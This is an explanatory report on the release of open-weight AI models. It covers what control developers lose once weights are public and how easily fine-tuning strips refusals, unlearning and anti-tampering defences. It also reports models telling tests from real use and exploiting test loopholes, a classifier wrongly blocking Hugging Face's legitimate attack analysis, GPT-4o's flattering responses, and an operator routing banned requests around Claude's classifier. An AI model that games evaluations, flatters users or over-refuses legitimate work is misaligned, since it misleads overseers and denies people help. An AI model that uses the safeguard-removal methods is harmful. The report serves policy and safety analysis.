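# Publishing the weights of an evaluated AI model: what control the developer gives up, and who can check its safety claims

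## What does it mean to publish a model's weights, and what has been decided by then?

Publishing the weights of an AI model means putting the finished model online as files that anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They start out arbitrary, and the model produces nonsense. The developer then runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the output becomes useful. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another lies in these numbers, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

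The hardware needed to run an open model varies a good deal. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. The strongest open models need a data centre or a rented share of one, while weaker ones run on equipment that a small firm can buy.

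### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private. The model runs on computers that the company controls, and people use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs send it requests). In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares this to renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. Anthropic's Claude and most versions of OpenAI's GPT are hosted models, which the press usually calls "closed".

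An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company can run the model on its own machines, keep its data in house, and continue using the model if the developer withdraws it or raises the price. It can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its customer correspondence so that the model answers in the bank's style. Fine-tuning can also add abilities the developer never intended or remove caution the developer put in.

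"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things on the strict definition, though writers often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks an AI developer for an account of the training data as well as the weights and code. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included such an account. Fully open models are rare, but a Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. For most published models, an outsider can study the weights without knowing what the model was trained on. Licences also differ. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, classes OpenAI's gpt-oss models as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use, though anyone can download both.

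Developers try to prevent misuse in two places. Built-in safeguards are in the weights. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to cook methamphetamine because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Service-layer safeguards run on the company's computers, around a hosted model. If monitoring detects a pattern of suspicious requests from one user, the company can close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this to users whose misuse of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

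A downloaded copy of a model keeps its trained refusals until someone bypasses them or trains them out, but it immediately loses the protections in the developer's service layer, such as account monitoring. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, slightly overstates the loss when he tells CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards "are gone". Other companies can also host an open-weight model and add their own protections. Inc. Russia, a business news site, notes that cloud providers offer DeepSeek's R1 model independently of DeepSeek. In that case the cloud provider chooses the filters, and DeepSeek has no say in them.

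### From training to release

By the time the files go online the developer has taken a series of decisions, usually in much the same order.

The developer trains the model in stages before publishing its weights. After the long initial run, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work and trains it to refuse certain requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gains in ability come increasingly from work done after the initial run.

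The next step is to test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests have become harder to do reliably. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

The results affect how much protection the developer adds. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Whether such a release makes sense depends on what the safeguards are and whether they will still be in place when people use the model.

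Larger developers write a safety framework in advance to set out how they will make these decisions. It specifies what to test, which results count as dangerous and what must follow from them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. According to METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the core of the procedure is that the developer compares its results with fixed tiers of risk, judges whether its protections are adequate to the risk it measured, and decides on that basis whether to go ahead with development, release or use.

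The line between one tier and the next is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands extra protection or forbids release. "Can give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon" would be one. Some developers draw the line by comparison with other models instead. DeepSeek did so in a policy of 3 December 2026, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. As Inc. Russia explains the scheme, DeepSeek will place each model on one of three levels:

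- L1, for a model that trails the best open-weight models in the area concerned. DeepSeek can publish it after the standard checks.
- L2, for a model that equals or beats the best open-weight models but trails the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3, for a model that equals or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

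Thresholds of this sort move as other companies publish stronger models. A model that counts as L3 today could fall to L1 within a year or so, even if its capabilities haven't changed. This is reasonable for judging what a release adds to the tools people already have, but less so for judging how much harm the model can do.

After the tests and the safeguards, someone inside the company has to approve the release. This can be a hosted launch (the model runs on servers the company controls), publication of the weights, or both. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights. DeepSeek's new policy formally separates the two decisions. Approval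 to offer a model on its website or through its API no longer includes permission to publish the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports, and the company plans to test candidates for publication with the service-layer safeguards switched off.

Not every developer visibly follows this order. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called it "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped them, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or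 about 31 models. The companies may have tested many more, but outsiders cannot tell because the figure covers only published results.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Many large developers now publish some models and hold others back. OpenAI publishes its gpt-oss models but keeps the GPT series closed, Google publishes Gemma but not Gemini, and Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest only through an API. Anthropic keeps Claude closed. The most capable open-weight models come mainly from China, where Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the maker of the GLM models) all publish at or near the top of their range. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from an American company. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight,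 and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

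"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times on resampled data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the estimated gap would have been six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why even its method may understate the gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Second, closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some independent support for the first reason. It compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two,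 though its authors admit that their data are imperfect.

The newest estimate is a little shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo the figure was 177 days. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes the weights of a stronger model. Any single figure therefore depends on the date of measurement, which is a reason to prefer averages like Epoch's.

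For safety, the general gap matters less than the gap in dangerous abilities, which has been measured directly for cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and placed it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish a trend.

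The gap may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because American export rules have cut their developers' access to chips and closed developers have made it harder to train rival models on their models' output. Nobody has yet measured a lag that large on the general indices.

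Even a nine-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or establish a profession of auditors. Someone who downloads the best open-weight model in December 2026 gets roughly what the leading hosted services offered between late spring and the beginning of September. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April, scored about the same on Epoch's index as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. Similar general scores do not show that two models are equally capable in biology or hacking. But downloadable models are now about as capable in general as the 2025 models to which several companies began adding safeguards against biological misuse.

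The developer decides whether to publish such a model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this decision rests on the developer's judgement alone, with no shared standard to guide it. People in industry and government disagree about whether the strongest models should be open. By the time the developer publishes the files, it has chosen the tests, set the thresholds and approved the result, and it cannot recall the files afterwards. The open questions are how much effect its safety standards still have on a model that other people run and alter, and who else can check the claims on which it based its decision to publish.

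## What can a developer no longer do once the weights are public?

A developer that hosts a model controls who may use it, which version they get and whether it runs at all. After publication, the developer keeps these powers only over the copies on its own servers. Moonshot, for example, can still close an account on its Kimi service, but it has no control over a copy of Kimi that a stranger runs in a rented data centre. The table shows how publication affects seven controls that a safety plan might rely on.

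| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a faulty version | The developer moves every user back to an earlier version | The developer can delete its own files and ask others to do the same |
| Repair | Every user gets the repaired version when the developer installs it | Each holder decides whether to install the repaired version |
| Monitoring | The developer can scan requests, within its privacy terms | The developer learns of misuse only if somebody reports it |
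| Banning users | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Access for vetted people only | The developer checks who users are before it offers them risky abilities | Anyone can download the files |
| Changing the usage policy | New terms cover everyone who goes on using the service | New terms cover new versions, and enforcing the old ones means legal action |
| Shutting the model down | The developer switches it off | Copies go on running |

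### Recall and repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have deleted its own files, making the model harder to find, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

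The developer of a hosted model can also fix it without changing the weights. After Anthropic found customers using Claude to write software for weapons, it added new classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) to block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. Such a change applies to every customer it is meant for, including those who don't want it.

The developer can't install a filter on someone else's machine, so its main way to fix downloaded copies is to publish new weights. In joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retrained weights may arrive later than the threats they are meant to counter. They advise businesses to maintain their own protections that can be updated quickly, such as input filters and access limits (summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden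 falls on enterprises*). Quick repairs are therefore left to whoever runs each copy, and although some operators will make them well, others won't know that a repair is needed.

A developer can still sign the files cryptographically, which lets a business confirm that it received the version the developer published. The signature doesn't stop people who want an altered version from using one. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the signature before testing how the model behaves, because other people may have altered and repackaged the model before the business gets it.

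A developer may not try to fix a problem that others report. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons and alerted Moonshot, but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. A prompt response would have helped customers of Moonshot's own service, but everyone else would have had to wait for new weights and choose to install them.

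### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) illustrates what hosting makes possible and where hosting falls short. The report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. They were working scientists, and the same research could have led to vaccines or painkillers.

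The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its location by sending traffic through American servers and its content by using a service that retains no customer data. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found.

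The bans did not keep these people out. The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities, and Claude was helping to edit the chikungunya group's research papers. The classifier had more effect, because the platform's developer stopped trying to get sensitive biology questions past it. The developer sent them to more permissive models from other companies instead, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

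The other four cases are just as mixed. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In another case Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. They also let through most of the work in the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, and Anthropic says this was by design. The formal ground for banning the accounts in those two cases was that they had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, rather than the research itself.

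Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that hosting is safer, and it withholds the names of the institutions, countries and agents involved, so outsiders can't check the cases. But the report is hardly flattering to the company, since it includes a failed ban and a dangerous-looking application that went through. Anthropic also bans accounts routinely. A separate analysis by the company drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

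If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no blocked request to investigate. Anthropic's report describes a case close to this. A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform uses language models that run on the premises. Anthropic closed the account, which interrupted the design work, but the platform stayed in operation. The report doesn't name those models. Their developers couldn't stop the platform by closing an account either.

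### Vetted access, new terms and shutdown

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone with worse aims, because both ask the same technical questions. It argues that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, in which the developer checks people and their institutions before giving them access. This is a plausible response, and a developer can use it while it hosts the model. It could also send the weights to a few chosen laboratories under contract, but that would not be publishing them. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer restrict them to people it has checked.

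Casper and colleagues recommend releasing the model in stages as a temporary compromise. The developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still revise its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which left some time for this, but not enough to catch a fault that takes thirty days to surface.

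Vetting and filtering can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. According to CBS News, Claude's safeguards wrongly blocked the analysis as an attempted exploit, so the staff used open-weight models instead. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer obstruct legitimate users by mistake, and a fair comparison has to count this as a benefit.

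A host can easily change its terms. ConductAtlas' *Meta may remove Content without notice*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, records that in October 2026 Meta added an exhibit on access through hosted platforms to its model API terms. Customers who dislike new terms can leave, but they can't take the model with them. A host can also retire a model. The bird flu researcher had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to another model when Anthropic withdrew it, whereas someone with a downloaded copy of a model can keep using it.

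### A flaw found on day 30

To see how much these differences matter, suppose that two developers release similar models on the same day. One hosts its model for 1,000 organisations, while the other publishes the weights and 1,000 organisations each run a copy. On day 30 someone discovers the same serious flaw in both models, and on day 44 both developers have a repaired version ready. One organisation running the flawed version for one day counts as one organisation-day of exposure. Each model accumulates 30,000 organisation-days before anyone notices the flaw, so the count starts on day 30 and ends on day 365.

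The assumptions for the downloaded copies are invented, since nobody publishes figures for how fast holders replace a flawed model:

- Nobody downloads the flawed version after day 30.
- No organisation adds a filter of its own or stops using its copy while it waits.
- Organisations that install the repaired version do so 30 days after it comes out, on average.
- The remaining organisations never install it.

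| Situation | Days 30 to 44 | Days 44 to 365 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, service suspended on day 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted, service left running until the repair | 14,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Downloaded, all 1,000 install the repair | 14,000 | 30,000 | 44,000 |
| Downloaded, 950 install the repair | 14,000 | 44,550 | 58,550 |
| Downloaded, 700 install the repair | 14,000 | 117,300 | 131,300 |

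Even if every organisation eventually installs the repair, the downloaded model has about three times the exposure of the hosted one. If 300 organisations never install it, the downloaded model has more than nine times the exposure, and the total keeps rising by 300 organisation-days a day after the year ends. Most of that exposure comes from the organisations that never update, so their number affects the total much more than the developer's speed does. Cutting the repair time from 14 days to 7 would reduce exposure by about 7,000 organisation-days if everyone updates, and by about 5,000 if 300 never do.

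The example treats all 1,000 organisations alike, which is reasonable if the flaw hurts the people who run the model. They will want to replace a model that leaks their users' passwords, for instance. It is much less reasonable if the flaw is a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed, such as designing pathogens. The organisations that matter most are then the few that want that ability, and they have every reason to keep the old version. If there are ten of them, the hosted service gives them at most 140 organisation-days with the flawed version after the flaw is discovered. Downloaded copies give them 3,350 by the end of the year, about 24 times as many, and nothing the developer does for its other users reduces that number.

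This makes bans look more useful than the chikungunya case suggests. An operator who evades a ban by returning to a hosted service under a new name gets whatever version the developer is running by then, and can't get the old model back.

### Licence terms

The developer still has some influence over published weights, most formally through the licence, the terms under which it offers the files. Some licences restrict what people may do with a model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, for example, requires users to comply with the law and anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Others, such as the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences long used for ordinary software, allow nearly any use.

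According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models carry a permissive licence, 223 of them Apache 2.0 and 63 MIT. Such a licence conflicts with an acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses that a developer may publish with its model, and the licence often prevails. Meta's 2026 open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, also has an Apache 2.0 licence instead of the more restrictive Llama terms, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

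Restrictive terms may not be enforceable anyway. Such a licence relies on copyright, which makes it illegal to copy a protected work without permission and lets the owner attach conditions to that permission. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions become much harder to enforce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect them. American copyright requires a human author, and weights are produced by an automated training process. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it would probably treat the weights as functional, like a machine part, and copyright doesn't cover functional things. There is no settled precedent, so a developer that sued could still win.

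The terms also tend to disappear as models are reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses and licensed the application under permissive terms. The model's original developer may have no remedy against later recipients. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that the first recipient has no duty to enforce the restrictions on the next recipient, and that the original developer can't sue that next recipient either.

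Apparently no one has enforced the licence in the best-known alleged breach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited, and treats the case as evidence that licences are hard to enforce. Legal pressure short of a lawsuit has had some effect. The Heretic project, which publishes altered versions of open models, removed everything derived from Llama from its repositories after a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a second-hand account of the project's statement. The project also announced that it would copy its work to more sites and develop ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

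*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that most private companies will comply with licence terms because breaking them carries a legal risk. That seems right, so a licence can shape how banks and software firms use a model. It will have little effect on an army or on someone already planning a crime.

### Removal by hosting sites

A developer can also ask the websites that distribute models to take copies down. A single notice can cover many copies on one site. In March 2023, GitHub applied a copyright notice from Meta (2023) to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the original and the copies that users had made from it. A website that receives such a notice usually removes the material without deciding whether the copyright claim is sound, because American law protects it from liability if it removes the material. A developer can therefore get files removed even though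 its copyright in the weights is doubtful.

Websites also have their own rules, but these aren't designed to enforce a developer's safety policy. GitHub told the Financial Times that it forbids content that directly supports active attacks (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, republished by The Irish Times, 2026). It allows code that people could use to develop malicious software because it considers such code valuable for education and security research. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their trained refusals. It evidently doesn't take models down for that reason alone.

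Withdrawing published weights achieves little, even when the developer acts quickly. A Microsoft research team released the WizardLM-2 family of language models in April 2024 and took it down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required release step that checks how readily a model produces abusive text. By the time the team withdrew the models, other people had downloaded the weights. They put copies back on Hugging Face, and the model stayed in circulation.

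Microsoft did most of what one could ask of a company in this position. It had a rule requiring a toxicity test before release, noticed within a day that its own team had broken it, and withdrew the model. Microsoft no longer offered the model, but the public still had the copies already downloaded. A missing toxicity test is a modest worry, but the public would also have kept those copies if the team had skipped a test for biological weapons.

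### Better versions, and the companies that run them

Developers probably have more influence by releasing new models than by withdrawing old ones. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's major update to R1 in 2025 brought the model back within close range of the best closed models. That gave people a reason to switch that had nothing to do with safety. A developer can therefore combine a repair with better performance, so that users who have never heard of the flaw still install the new version. This works less well for organisations that have fine-tuned the old version, since they have to repeat the fine-tuning, and it doesn't work at all on people who want the flaw.

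The other promising route is through the companies that run open-weight models for others. A cloud provider can close accounts, monitor requests and replace one version with another, much as a developer can with a model it hosts. Suppose that in the earlier example 600 of the 1,000 organisations use cloud providers that install the repair on day 44, and that 30% of the other 400 never install it. The total exposure falls by more than half, from 131,300 organisation-days to 60,920.

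The developer can't order a cloud provider to do this. It can ask, and it may have some leverage through a commercial contract or licence conditions that the provider takes seriously. A permissive licence gives it none. The provider's protections also do little to stop a determined user, who can switch to whichever provider checks its users least. The operator in the chikungunya case did something very similar when Claude wouldn't answer.

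### The European Commission's power to order a recall

Governments can add legal force to a withdrawal. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* reproduces in its current form, concerns general-purpose AI models, the broad class that includes GPT, Claude and Kimi. It lets the European Commission request three kinds of action from a model's provider, which is normally the developer:

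- to comply with the Act's basic obligations for such models
- to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
- to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses its request. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The power to make these requests applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

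The Act can still apply to a developer that gives its weights away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* inserts the Act's definition of making a model available into the text of the article. This definition covers any model that a business supplies commercially in the EU, even for free. A company that publishes weights to attract customers would probably meet the definition, but a hobbyist who uploads a copy of them probably would not.

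An order could make the developer close its hosted service in the EU, delete its official files and stop supplying the model to European businesses. In ordinary product law, a withdrawal stops further sales and a recall brings back what customers already have. A carmaker can carry out a recall because registration records show who owns the cars. A developer whose files anyone could download has no such list, and it can't verify that people who promise to delete their copies have done so. Article 93 is also addressed to providers, so on its face it doesn't apply to other people who hold copies. An order about the EU market also doesn't bind people outside the EU.

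The Commission might also act too late, because an evaluation and a structured dialogue take time, and copies of WizardLM-2 spread beyond Microsoft's control in about a day. A recall order could still have a large practical effect on a published model, because law-abiding companies would hesitate to build products on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. But the order would come closest to a real recall if the Commission issued it while the developer was still only hosting the model, as Moonshot was for those eleven days in July. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and that it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

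## How well do safeguards inside the weights survive in other people's hands?

When a copy of a model leaves the developer's servers, the only safeguards certain to go with it are the ones in its weights. Whoever holds the copy can change the weights, so the strength of those safeguards depends on how much effort it takes to remove them. Removing trained refusals takes very little effort, but restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the model takes more, mainly because someone has to find the right material to train it on.

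### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long initial run in which it learns to predict text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Developers later train it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds to questions about viruses but leaves most of its knowledge of virology intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

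Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change the model's tendency to decline, without teaching it anything about viruses. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue more generally in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately, and that removing one afterwards is extremely hard.

Refusals fail in hosted models too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. A host at least has its service-layer safeguards to fall back on.

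### Removals since 2023

Researchers began to measure what it takes to remove a model's safeguards in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the early results. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Another did something similar with roughly 100 examples. A third removed the safeguards of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers, although a developer can detect that kind of attempt and cut off the account.

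These results concerned whether a model will answer. "Unlearning" techniques target the knowledge itself, training a finished model further to erase information about a dangerous subject. According to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update, people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, put the figure as low as ten examples, which can be unrelated to the dangerous subject.

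The ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model any virology, so the virology must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer. It matters that such a developer has put its name to a document that says current safeguards of this sort are easy to undo.

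### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer correspondence. The letters are harmless but include no examples of refusals, and training on them adjusts the same weights that produced the model's refusals. The resulting model may write good letters but also help a customer with something the original would have declined.

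O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of accident in *Deep Ignorance*. They took models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection, which had been among the strongest defences in earlier comparisons, soon stopped working.

Removing a model's safeguards by accident is in one way worse than removing them deliberately, because an attacker knows they are gone. A company that accidentally removes them while fine-tuning a model for its own purposes may keep relying on the developer's published safety results, which apply only to the original model. The company can discover the problem by testing its own version, but it has to know that fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

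### Altered copies in circulation

Fine-tuning one of the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. This offers limited reassurance, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload the modified model for anyone able to run it.

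Casper and colleagues report "thousands" of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, but they give no exact figure. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", which suggests a similar scale. That number is rough at best, because it probably includes many repackaged copies of the same altered model and leaves out altered models whose uploaders used another word. Neither count shows how many people use these models or what for. Most of the models may well be used by hobbyists who find refusals annoying.

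According to Bengio and colleagues' update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One way for a developer to make safeguards last is to simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. The best-known method of this type is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Özcan and colleagues call it promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

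O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its own experiments because the method was expensive and delicate to run.

TAR is typical. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and found that people who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When others attack the same defences, the best of them hold for only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after processing a batch of examples. At 16 examples a step, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, several hundred steps is several thousand examples, so the gap between the claims and the outside tests is somewhat smaller than it first appears. Even so, these defences offer little protection against someone who can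 leave a computer running overnight.

Safeguards fail partly because the defender has to choose which attacks to simulate, and the attacker can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods train against a narrow class of attacks. People also compress, prune and merge models, often for good reasons, and each of these changes can weaken safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that current safeguards typically fail across this range of modifications. The few methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, and a company is unlikely to publish a noticeably worse model when its competitors don't.

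Özcan and colleagues mention a different approach, Deep-Lock, which might encrypt the weights so that only people with a key could modify them. If it worked, it would also stop the bank from fine-tuning the model without permission, and people want open weights in large part for the freedom to do that.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The more successful approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. The model then never learns it, so an attacker who strips away the model's safeguards has nothing to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* is the main test of this idea.

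O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on the same amount of text, and filtered the text for some models but not others. The strong filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms associated with biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, they also tried a weaker filter, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

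The researchers measured the effect with a public test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless to publish. It is easy to score well on multiple-choice tests of this kind without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the harder of the two remaining versions, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On general tests of knowledge and common sense, they matched the unfiltered model.

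The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning those subjects, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had quickly defeated circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

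#### What it costs to put the knowledge back

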